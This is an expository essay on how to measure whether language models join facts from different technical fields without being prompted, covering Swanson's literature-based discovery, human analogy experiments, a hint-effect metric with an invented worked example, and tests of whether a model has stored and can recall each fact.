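# Evaluating Whether AI Systems Combine Knowledge Across Technical Fields Unprompted

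## What it means to combine knowledge unprompted

An AI system combines knowledge unprompted when it joins facts or methods from different technical fields without being told that they belong together. Evaluators try to measure how often this happens, which is harder than measuring whether a system can follow such a link once someone points it out. The standard example of such a link comes from medicine, and a person found it decades before today's language models existed.

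In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict sharply in the cold. He had not run an experiment. Researchers had reported that dietary fish oil had several effects on blood and blood vessels, including that eicosapentaenoic acid, one of its fatty acids, can make blood less viscous. Others had reported that the blood of Raynaud's patients could be abnormally viscous, but no paper had connected the two findings.

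Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the pattern using letters. If one literature establishes that A affects B, and another that B affects C, then anyone who reads both can suspect that A affects C. Here A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's, and B, the *bridge*, is viscosity along with a few other changes in the blood and vessels. From here on, a *connection* is a relation between facts or methods from different fields that explains, predicts or solves something neither does alone. Swanson used citations to judge whether a connection had gone unnoticed. If two literatures never cite each other, and no third paper cites them together, then probably nobody has argued from both in print. Somebody may still have had the thought privately, which citations cannot show.

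The pattern is only a reason to suspect that A affects C. A may change B too little to matter for C, or it may also act on C by another route. Swanson and Smalheiser encountered this problem with indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. Clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that it might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but one of the indirect links they found suggested that it could make patients' cognitive problems worse. They therefore described their aim as drawing attention to a link that may be worth investigating.

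Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, cited a controlled trial of 32 patients at Albany Medical College as support for the fish oil link. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), is more qualified. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack set in rose from about 31 minutes to about 47, but the benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, and not in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. The trial was small, and a reader who knew only that A affects B and B affects C could not have predicted this difference.

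The fish oil link was one of a great many possible links, which is easy to overlook now that it seems almost obvious. A thousand topics make 499,500 possible pairs, and ten thousand make nearly 50 million. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a computer search that started from Raynaud's and ranked other items by how many intermediate terms they shared with it, whether or not their relation to the disease was already known. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. In a similar list for migraine, magnesium, another of Swanson's finds, ranked 166th. Swanson had not searched in this open-ended way, but someone working down either list would have had many other candidates to consider first.

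People who build software for this kind of work distinguish two tasks. In closed discovery, the user supplies both A and C and the program looks for a B, while in open discovery the user supplies only A or C. Swanson and Smalheiser's program, ARROWSMITH, could suggest candidates for the second literature but left much of the work to the user. Given two sets of article titles, it removed about 5,000 uninformative words, listed the words the sets had in common, and left an expert to decide whether any were meaningful.

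### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, the *training data*, by adjusting its internal numbers, the *weights*, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the head of the AI company Anthropic gave the example that a model has to have the answer to continue "two plus two equals". Developers then train the model further to answer questions and work through problems. Many current models write out reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer.

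The *context* is the text the model can read during one run: the user's prompt, any attached documents, and whatever the model has written so far. For Swanson's kind of problem, it matters a good deal how the model gets the two facts. An evaluator can paste a fish oil paper and a Raynaud's paper into the context, a few lines apart. Or the model may have learned both facts in training, from unrelated documents, in which case it can combine them only if the question or its own reasoning happens to bring up both.

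A *scaffold* is the program around a model that feeds it material, calls it repeatedly and acts on its output. One scaffold might give a model a thousand abstracts in pairs and save every pair that the model marks as promising. The model would be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but the scaffold would determine which abstracts it compares.

### Five cue levels

How much an evaluator can learn from a success depends on the *cue level*, which is how much of a hint the prompt contained. The table shows the five levels, using Raynaud's as the example.

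| Cue level | What the evaluator provides | What a success counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts shown | The viscosity finding for fish oil, the viscosity finding for Raynaud's, and the question whether they are related | Recognition |
| Problem plus a named field | "What might help Raynaud's patients? Consider research on dietary fats." | A connection made with help |
| Problem plus a bare hint | "What might help Raynaud's patients? Work in another field may be useful." | A connection made with help |
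| Problem, no hint | "What might help Raynaud's patients?" | Unprompted connection |
| No problem set | A collection of medical papers, or nothing at all, and no question to answer | Seeking |

*Recognition* is seeing that two items are related when both are given. An *unprompted connection* is one the model makes when nothing in the prompt names the second field or says that a connection exists. *Seeking* is looking for connections when no particular problem has been set. A connection the model finds while seeking is also unprompted, unless the instructions said that one existed.

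Although the bare hint names no field and no fact, the model can infer from it that looking outside the problem's own field is likely to help. A researcher with a real problem usually doesn't know that. Most problems are either solved with their own field's methods or not solved at all, so searching distant literatures is mostly a waste of time. Deciding when to search them is part of the ability under test.

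In practice, the levels have no sharp boundaries. A question about "treatments, including dietary ones" contains no formal hint but still reveals part of the answer. The example in the table would make a poor test today because any current model's training data very likely includes accounts of Swanson's work. The same problem affects every attempt to replay his discoveries.

### Patel's question and Cowen's reply

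In the same 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised more or less everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and realise that this pointed to a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said that the models, especially in biology, already had much of the knowledge that discoveries need but were not quite skilled enough to combine it, though he thought they were close.

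The economist Tyler Cowen repeated the question in early 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The post recalls his 2023 quip, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," but Cowen was now less sure of it. That June, RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) still had no example of a model turning its training data into a new conceptual discovery. It also predicted that people would struggle to agree on how much credit a model deserved for any given idea. The premise that there are no examples is now outdated, because in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove a nearly 80-year-old conjecture in geometry.

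The argument around the question has aged better than the premise. Patel raised it again in the spring of 2025 with the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, this time with Swanson's magnesium case as the example. (Patel's retelling has magnesium curing a lot of migraines. Swanson and Smalheiser's claim is more modest: more than a dozen research groups had since reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or a favourable response to supplements.)

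Alexander replied that people mostly can't do this either. English speakers use "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing a common root, yet find it plausible as soon as they read about it in an etymological dictionary. Coming up with a link is harder than checking it, even for someone who has all the pieces in memory. Patel countered with the example of the scholar David Anthony, who used shared words for "wheel" and "cart" to argue that speakers of many Indian and European languages had a common ancestor population, years before genetic evidence supported this. To Alexander, this looked like the result of long thought, good heuristics and a moment when the right words happened to come up together.

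Both of them seem partly right. Anthony's case shows that people sometimes make such connections, so it is reasonable to ask the same of a machine. But a person who makes one in a career misses a vast number of others, so a model's failure to make any particular connection is weak evidence against it. An evaluator needs to measure how often a model makes such connections on problems where someone knows that a link exists, preferably with a human rate for comparison.

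### Capability and default behaviour

If Cowen's quip was right, anyone who asked for the connections could get them, whereas Patel expected a system with so much knowledge to make them without being asked. A model could make connections when asked but not unprompted, and much of the disagreement about what models can do comes from confusing these two abilities.

*Capability* here means what a model can do when given hints, a scaffold or training for the purpose. *Default behaviour* means what it does when a user only types in a problem. Kokotajlo's answer to Patel was largely about this difference. He doubted that anybody had seriously tried to build scaffolds for making connections (Patel thought Google DeepMind had), and he suggested that larger models might notice more of them. He put the most emphasis on the fact that developers had not trained models to do it. Predicting the next word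 gives a model little training in connecting facts that no author has connected, because such connections rarely appear in the text it predicts.

Alexander guessed that such a scaffold for etymology would have the model compare every combination of words it has, write down the pairs that sound alike, and examine more closely any group that keeps turning up. Done naively, the number of pairs would grow too quickly, the same problem Swanson and Smalheiser described, so the model would need good rules of thumb for choosing which words to compare. Alexander expected that a model could learn them, much as a chess program learns which moves to explore further.

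This distinction limits what an evaluator can conclude from a result. Suppose a model never mentions fish oil when asked about Raynaud's, but explains the link correctly when given both facts. The omission does not show that the model cannot find the link, because a better scaffold or a little training might bring it out, and the correct explanation is not evidence that the model would ever have raised it unprompted. If an evaluator reports only one of these results, readers tend to assume the other based on what they already believed.

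### Who needs the measurement

One group forecasts how soon AI will automate research. Much of a scientist's value lies in seeing that a method from another field fits the problem at hand. If models can only make that connection when a person names the method, the person remains the bottleneck. OpenAI's announcement listed connecting ideas across distant areas among the abilities that lead toward more automated research. For forecasters, capability probably matters more than default behaviour, since a laboratory that wants automated research will build whatever scaffold it takes. Default behaviour still affects the cost, because a model that identifies the right field by itself saves its operator from paying for a search through the wrong ones.

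Safety evaluators have a different reason to care, which is that some dangerous projects are hard partly because no single source explains them. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said Anthropic had spent about six months with specialists studying what a biological attack would require. Some of the necessary information was easy to look up, but some was scattered across many textbooks or was tacit laboratory knowledge that no textbook contains. Models at the time sometimes supplied these missing pieces, but they could not supply most of them and sometimes made things up.

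The cue level, or how strongly the prompt hints at a connection, can stand in for the user's expertise. A specialist who already suspects that two findings belong together can put both in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise the link. A novice doesn't know that the second finding exists and so can't ask about it. A model that volunteers the link can help the novice where a search engine would not, because a search engine needs a query. A test that shows the model both facts will therefore miss the kind of help that matters most to a novice. Testing only default behaviour, however, misses what a determined user could get from the model by writing a scaffold.

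## Comparing answers with and without a hint

To measure how much a model's success depends on the prompt, an evaluator can set the same problem with and without a hint and compare the success rates. Psychologists ran this comparison on students in 1980, and their results are still a useful reference for how often people make such connections unaided.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle that Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. People rarely think of this, and only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects did, both with prompting from the experimenter.

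Before the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak's students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from all sides, but they have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The story has nothing to do with medicine, but in both problems a force has to reach the centre at full strength and cannot all take the same path. A match between the relations in two problems, whatever their subjects, is a *structural analogy*. To use it, a student has to pair the army with the rays and the fortress with the tumour, then adapt the general's plan for the doctor.

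Most students could use the story to solve the problem when the instructions told them to try. In the first experiment, all ten students who read the story found the converging-rays solution, three of them only after a reminder to use the story. None of the ten who read no story found it. In a larger written version, 76% of those who read the story gave at least part of the solution, compared with 8% of those who did not. A third group read about a general who splits up the army for a parade instead of an attack, so the plan was the same but the reason for it no longer matched the doctor's. In that group, 49% gave at least part of the solution.

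The fourth experiment tested whether students would think of the fortress story by themselves. They memorised three stories for what looked like a memory test, the second of which was the fortress story, then took a short break and got the tumour puzzle. Twelve of them were told that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, and eleven of those twelve solved the puzzle (92%). Of the fifteen who were not told this, three solved it (20%). Two of those three gave only part of the solution and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student in fifteen noticed the analogy. Both groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so the students without the hint mostly knew the story but did not see that it was relevant.

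In a fifth experiment, Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories, and 43% of students found the solution before any hint and 76% by the end. It made no difference whether students had started on the puzzle before reading the story. Bauernschmidt later repeated the basic comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped significantly.

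The hint in the fourth experiment was stronger than it looks, because it narrowed the search to three stories and a student could try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak pointed out that nobody can do that in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might be useful.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) takes these results as evidence that analogy across fields is hard for people too, and suggests that they miss analogies partly because they lack knowledge of the subject. This explanation fits the fourth experiment poorly, since there is no reason to think the students with the hint knew more medicine than the others. But Kilov seems right that people also find these analogies hard, so a model that makes an unprompted connection on 20% of problems is not obviously doing worse than a person would.

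### What comes to mind and what makes a good match

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) studied why people miss these analogies. They separated what brings a past case to mind from what makes it a sound basis for conclusions.

In one of their stories, a hunter shoots featherless arrows at a hawk called Karla and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The analogous story is about a small country whose neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles. The country offers to sell the neighbour its computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. A third story resembles the first only on the surface. In it, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with them.

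In the second experiment, 36 students read 20 such stories along with 12 fillers. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote out any of the earlier stories that came to mind. Surface matches reminded them of the original 53% of the time, and analogies only 12%. Other students rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the analogies 4.16 and the surface matches 2.70. So what people remembered had little to do with what they considered a good match. The size of the gap in recall depends on the details of the experiment. An earlier version found 78% for surface matches and 44% for analogies.

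To test whether the students had forgotten the plots and kept only the characters, Gentner and colleagues had a new group choose, after a week, between two stories that both resembled the original on the surface, only one of which had the same pattern of cause and effect. They picked the right one 82% of the time, so they had stored the pattern. Another group chose between two stories with unfamiliar characters and did little better than chance, at 55%, so the difficulty was in recalling the old story from the new one.

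Something similar may be true of language models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which models did well when surface and structure agreed but struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface. Connections between technical fields are often hard to see on the surface because each field has its own vocabulary. An evaluator who writes both halves of an item in the same words will probably overestimate the model's ability to make these connections.

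### The same materials given to language models

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 using nearly the same procedure as with the students. Given the tumour puzzle alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When the general's story came before the puzzle, it found the converging-rays solution. When two irrelevant stories were added, it went back to the injection, but when the prompt also told it to consider the earlier stories, it identified the right one and solved the puzzle. The resemblance to the human results is striking, but this part of the study describes individual answers and gives no success rates, and the model is now four years old.

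Webb and colleagues also used the stories from 1993, asking which of two stories was more analogous to a source story. GPT-3 did clearly worse than students. By 2025 the gap had largely closed. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 85% for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and 85% for students. But these tests put all the stories in the prompt, so they measure recognition and omit the step where people usually fail.

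Inani and colleagues tried a form of hint in which the model first wrote guidance for itself and then answered with that guidance in the prompt. This raised the two scores to 88.5% and 91.5%. The sample guidance they print compares both candidates and explains why one fits better, so it nearly states the answer. Some of the gain may also come from letting the model reason first, since the ordinary prompt required a one-word reply.

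Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, came closer to the 1980 design. They gave 199 master's students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4 two source stories and two business problems, with and without a hint that an analogy might exist. Each story fitted one problem and was irrelevant to the other. The 1980 comparisons with and without a hint used a single puzzle, which the fortress story always fitted, so they could not show whether students would also apply that story to a problem it did not fit. GPT-4 solved the problems more often than the students did, but was worse at matching them to the right stories. It almost never missed the relevant story but often matched the irrelevant one too. The students made few false matches but missed many true ones. A correct solution therefore does not establish that the model made the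 connection, and an evaluator has to score solutions and matches separately.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), a more recent study, uses hints of increasing strength to test whether models apply a practical constraint they already know. It does not examine links between fields, but the same design can be used to study them. Across six models, accuracy rose with each stronger hint, while the average over three matched controls stayed flat. Without the controls, the rise could have come from added text of any kind making part of the problem more prominent.

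### Why the human design transfers badly

Textbooks and papers have retold the tumour puzzle for decades, usually with its solution and often with the story of the general. A current model has very probably been trained on all of this. If it answers "converging rays" at once, it may be repeating a memorised answer. In that case the hint adds nothing and the two success rates are equal, as they would be for a model that noticed every analogy without a hint. New stories with the same structure help only partly, because the idea of splitting a force and bringing it together is now familiar too.

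The other difficulty is that a story in the context is itself a cue. Gick and Holyoak noted that an analogous story works as a kind of hint even if nobody says to use it. The cue is probably stronger for a model, since text in its context is normally there because a user thought it mattered, and the text stays available while the model writes its answer. Students who have memorised a story for a memory test have good reason to think they are done with it. A "no hint" condition with the story in the prompt is therefore closer to showing the model both facts than to asking it an open question.

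Gentner's students waited a week between reading the first stories and the second, and a single prompt has no equivalent delay. What the model learned in training is a better counterpart to a person's long-term memory than the prompt is. Webb and colleagues made a related point about GPT-3, which went back to its old answer as soon as the story was no longer in its context.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect, though, because a person can't forget a hint and try the puzzle again without it. Gick and Holyoak had to compare separate groups or give the hint last, which also gave students more time. To check whether extra time alone would help, they had ten students read an irrelevant story and make the same repeated attempts. One had solved the puzzle at the start, and the other nine never did. With a model, an evaluator can start a fresh run for each condition and test every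 item both with and without the hint.

### Defining the hint effect

The *hint effect* is the difference between the two success rates, on items whose parts the model knows:

Hint effect = P(success | hint, parts known) − P(success | no hint, parts known)

P stands for probability, the bar means "given", and the parts are the separate facts or methods that the connection joins. In Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment, the recall test checked that students knew the story, and the hint effect was 92% − 20%, or about 72 percentage points. That figure is rough because it comes from only 27 students and one puzzle, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 13 points. In the fifth experiment, 12 of the 37 students who read the general's story solved the puzzle only after the hint, so the effect was about 32 points.

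The condition about the parts matters because missing knowledge distorts the hint effect, in a direction that depends on the hint. If the hint only names a field, a model that lacks the relevant fact will usually fail with or without the hint, which pulls the effect towards zero. If the hint states both facts, it also supplies the missing knowledge, which increases the effect for a reason unrelated to making connections. The evaluator therefore checks the parts first, in separate runs, because asking about them in the same context would give the model a cue.

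A low hint effect can also mean that there was little room for improvement. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) gave models correct hints on mathematics problems and found the largest gains where unaided scores were low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 68% to 87% on one set but gained little on another, where it already scored 92% unaided. A model that solves 90% of items unaided and one that solves 2% could both show a hint effect of 5 points, so the scores with and without the hint need to be reported alongside the effect.

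### A worked example

An invented item illustrates the numbers. K7 is a fictional polymer for seals that stiffens under 40 kHz ultrasound. Some wind turbines have devices that emit ultrasound at that frequency to keep bats away. At one wind farm, K7 seals keep failing at the turbines with these deterrents, and the ultrasound is the bridge between the deterrents and the polymer's stiffening.

No model's training data covers K7, so the evaluator trains the model on separate documents about the polymer and the deterrents, then checks that it can state each fact. The prompt contains a maintenance log. The item would be unsolvable without a record of which turbines have deterrents, so the evaluator includes this in a long equipment list in the log but leaves out any mention of sound. The evaluator accepts an answer only if the model explains that the ultrasound stiffens the seals. Noticing that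 failures and deterrents occur together is not enough.

Suppose the evaluator writes 200 items like this, each about a different pair of facts, and gets the results below. All the numbers are invented.

| Cue level | What the model gets besides the log | Connections reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts shown | The two facts, and the question why the seals fail | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Field named | The question, and "Consider work in acoustics" | 120 of 200 | 60% |
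| No hint | The question alone | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| No problem set | A request to summarise the log | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| No problem set, control items | The same request, where no connection exists | 8 of 200 (all false) | 4% |

The hint effect for naming the field is 60% − 25% = 35 points. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, its standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 26 to 44 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the effect.

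Because the same items appear in both conditions, the evaluator can estimate the difference more precisely by counting the items whose result changed. If the model solved 80 items only with the hint and 10 only without it, the difference is still 70 items, but the standard error falls to 4.0 points. Running each item ten times would make the rate for that item more reliable but would not increase the number of items. If all 200 items were the turbine story with different names, the true uncertainty would be much larger than either figure, because the model might be unusually good at that one story.

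The levels of help also separate the types of failure. If the model still solves every item with more help that it solves with less, then it solves 50 items unaided, another 70 when given the field, and another 50 only when given both facts. It fails the remaining 30 even with both facts. Those failures come from reasoning or recognition, so better recall would not fix them.

A raw count would be misleading for the request to summarise the log, so it should be compared with the result on *control items*, which look like real items but contain no connection to find. The control log is the same except that the seals are made of a different invented polymer, which the model has learned is unaffected by ultrasound, and they fail for another reason. Blaming the ultrasound for this failure is a *false alarm*. The model raised false alarms on 4% of the controls, so its 6% on real items is only 2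 points higher, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The model may therefore not be detecting real connections at all in this condition. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 2 points, the evaluator would need nearly 1,900 items of each type.

(When a model can report anything it likes, it is much harder to decide what counts as a false alarm. Here the evaluator made up the facts and knows the answer.)

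The hinted condition also needs control items, which the table lacks. Suppose the words "Consider work in acoustics" led the model to blame ultrasound in 40 of 200 control items, compared with 4 without the hint. The hint would then raise that rate by 18 points where there is no connection to find, so only about 17 of the 35 points would be specific to real connections. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* similarly subtracts the score of the best matched control from the score with a hint.

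### What a large hint effect can mean

Even a hint effect that remains after this correction has several possible explanations. The model may have known about K7 but not recalled it until it read "acoustics". It may have considered ultrasound but left it out because the question seemed to call for an ordinary mechanical cause. Or the hint may have given away the answer, since anyone who reads "acoustics" next to "bat deterrent" can guess the rest without knowing about K7.

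The evaluator can distinguish a retrieval failure from a habit of answering narrowly by widening the question without adding information, for example with "List every possible cause you can think of, however unlikely." Ultrasound should now appear on the list if the model had retrieved it but left it out of its first answer, and the instruction should help much less if the model had never retrieved it. Longer lists contain more lucky guesses, so the control items need the same instruction. If ultrasound appears in the chain of thought but not in the answer, the model retrieved it and left it out. Its absence from the chain of thought is weaker evidence of a retrieval failure, because *Unspoken Hints* found that models often use a hint without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

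The best way to test whether the hint gave away the answer is to give the same log, question and hint to a copy of the model that never learned the fact about K7. If the copy does nearly as well as the original, the hint and the log were enough, and the stored fact contributed little. If the original knew the fact but failed to retrieve it without the hint, the copy should do clearly worse, because a hint cannot bring up a fact that the copy does not have. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) used a similar check on puzzles that pair words with strings of symbols. In one condition, they removed the words to find out how often people and models could complete the pattern from the symbols alone.

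*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses very small hints for the same reason. It supplies only the first token of an answer, a word or piece of a word, and the model has to produce the rest. It also tries incorrect first tokens that fit the same type of answer and were equally likely beforehand. This comparison shows how much the hint's effect depends on the token being correct rather than merely plausible.

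The two remaining explanations are that the model habitually looks too narrowly or that the hint gives away the answer. To tell them apart, the evaluator can supply the hint's information without inviting the model to look further. For example, the log might mention in passing that the site had an acoustic survey in March, while the question stays the same. If the model only needed permission to look beyond mechanical causes, its success rate should hardly change. If the rate rises about as much as it did with the hint, the mention of acoustics explains the improvement. Both may well contribute. Because naming a field supplies both information and permission, it makes sense to test each separately and then together.

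Misleading hints show whether a model checks a suggestion before following it. In their first experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave some students a misleading version of the story, in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The equivalent for the doctor is to cut a path to the tumour, which the puzzle rules out. Eight of the ten students who read this version still proposed an operation of this kind, compared with 43% of the others. Even the helpful story made students less likely to suggest some other approaches. In the written experiment, 28% of students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the attack.

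For the turbine item, a misleading hint might be "Consider the chemistry of lubricants." If the success rate drops well below the 25% measured without a hint, the hint is leading the model away from answers it would otherwise have found. Users give hints like this unintentionally, because someone who asks why a seal keeps failing will often mention the cause they suspect.

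## Checking that the model knows each part

Evaluators calculate the hint effect using only items whose parts the model knows, so they have to find out which items those are. If a model never learned that K7 stiffens under ultrasound, its failure to explain the turbine seals isn't evidence about its ability to make connections. If a model knows each of two facts on 80% of items, and knowing one is independent of knowing the other, it knows both on only 64%. It would fail most of the other 36% however good it was at connecting facts.

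The obvious check is to ask the model for each fact once, in a separate run. However, the model may guess correctly without knowing the fact, or it may know the fact and still answer wrongly because the question starts from an unfamiliar detail. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

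### Storage and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's answers were right on either task. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the article's direction and two reversed. A fact counted as recalled only if the model got all four right most of the time.

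The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, more than storage, now limits how accurately such models answer factual questions. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if it passes either of two easy tests, but counts as recalled only if it passes all four harder ones.

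The reversed questions are better evidence. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when it was reversed. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models had apparently stored the association and struggled only to produce it. Rare facts were similarly hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read articles but directly recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for popular articles.

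Connecting fields often requires recalling a fact in reverse. Papers on fish oil report that it makes blood less viscous, but someone who starts from Raynaud's has to ask what makes blood less viscous. An evaluator who asks only "What does fish oil do to blood viscosity?" has checked just the easier direction. It makes sense to ask both questions and record the results separately, because a model that fails only the second can recall the fact in one direction but may be unable to retrieve it when starting from the problem.

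### Asking many times

In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the same question in many fresh runs, with enough randomness in the model's word choice for the answers to vary, and grades each answer. This gives a success rate for the fact instead of a single pass or fail.

The required success rate is a judgement call. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, 16 guesses will include at least one correct answer about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so one success in 16 is weak evidence that the model knows anything. Calderon and colleagues took eight answers per question and required a majority to be correct. This guards against luck, but it also rejects facts that the model could reach with more effort.

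Reasoning also affects whether a model recalls a fact, even when the question needs no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with reasoning on and off, up to 100 times per question. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers that they almost never reached without it. Extra computation explains part of this. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The content of the reasoning also helped, because recalling related facts made the right answer easier to retrieve.

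A check without reasoning can miss a fact that the model would recall while working on the actual problem, so the check and the problem should use the same reasoning setting. The instructions can also affect recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models recall facts less well than they can, and that they do better when the prompt explicitly asks them to think step by step.

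### Ranking right answers against wrong ones

Sampling only finds answers that the model produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead measured whether a model scores right answers above wrong ones, as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 answers to a question from the model.
2. Have another model mark each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. Add the reference answer if it never came up.
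4. Score every candidate, and calculate the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

A share of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The share depends on how the answers are scored. The score can be the probability that the model would generate the answer, or how strongly the model leans towards calling the answer true when shown it. It can also come from a *probe*, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

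One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right and four wrong candidate answers made eight right-wrong pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when ranked by probability, in five when the model judged each answer, and in all eight when ranked by the probe. The model had not produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in any of 1,000 samples.

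Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate in 9% of questions even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* when its internal knowledge exceeds the knowledge it expresses. The size of this gap varied a great deal between models, and all three were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

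It is unclear whether a test of connections should count such facts as known. A model that cannot produce a fact in 1,000 direct attempts is very unlikely to bring it up while thinking about something else, so an item that depends on that fact measures recall more than connection in the no-hint condition. The same item is fair when the prompt states both facts. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models, so they would usually have to use multiple-choice or true-or-false questions instead.

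### Supplying the first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* uses first-token cueing, which gives the model the first token of the correct answer. This is more help than an open question provides but less than a list of answers. The study excluded single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer. Across 16 open models, the cue fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

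A corrected answer could still be a guess. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might say Paris if told that the name starts with "P". Some evidence suggests that many of the corrected answers were not guesses of this kind. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong at first but right with the cue, it also got 77% right at least once in 16 attempts with reasoning and no cue, compared with 59% of all the questions it got wrong at first.

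The study's crossed-cue control tests the guessing explanation more directly by comparing correct first tokens with equally plausible incorrect ones. The researchers paired questions, such as two that ask for a city, and gave each question the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices. Each token was the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other, so a token that is easy to continue could not favour the right answers.

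The models followed both correct and incorrect cues. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after the correct token and on 78% after the incorrect one. But all four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one in 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. So they seem to recognise some correct beginnings that they would not have produced. This preference is fairly small and holds across a group of questions, so it is too weak to show whether a model knows any particular fact, which an evaluator needs to know when choosing items.

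### Facts the evaluator has planted

For invented items like the turbine seals, the evaluator teaches the model the facts by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of documents. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a model trained this way may retrieve a fact for one kind of request but not for another.

In one experiment, two copies of a small model went through two stages of training. In the first, one copy was trained on the capitals of fictional countries written only as statements, while the other was trained on the same capitals written as statements and in four other forms, such as questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Both then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When given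 the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form neither had been trained on, the copy whose first stage used only statements got 0% right, and the other got 97.7%.

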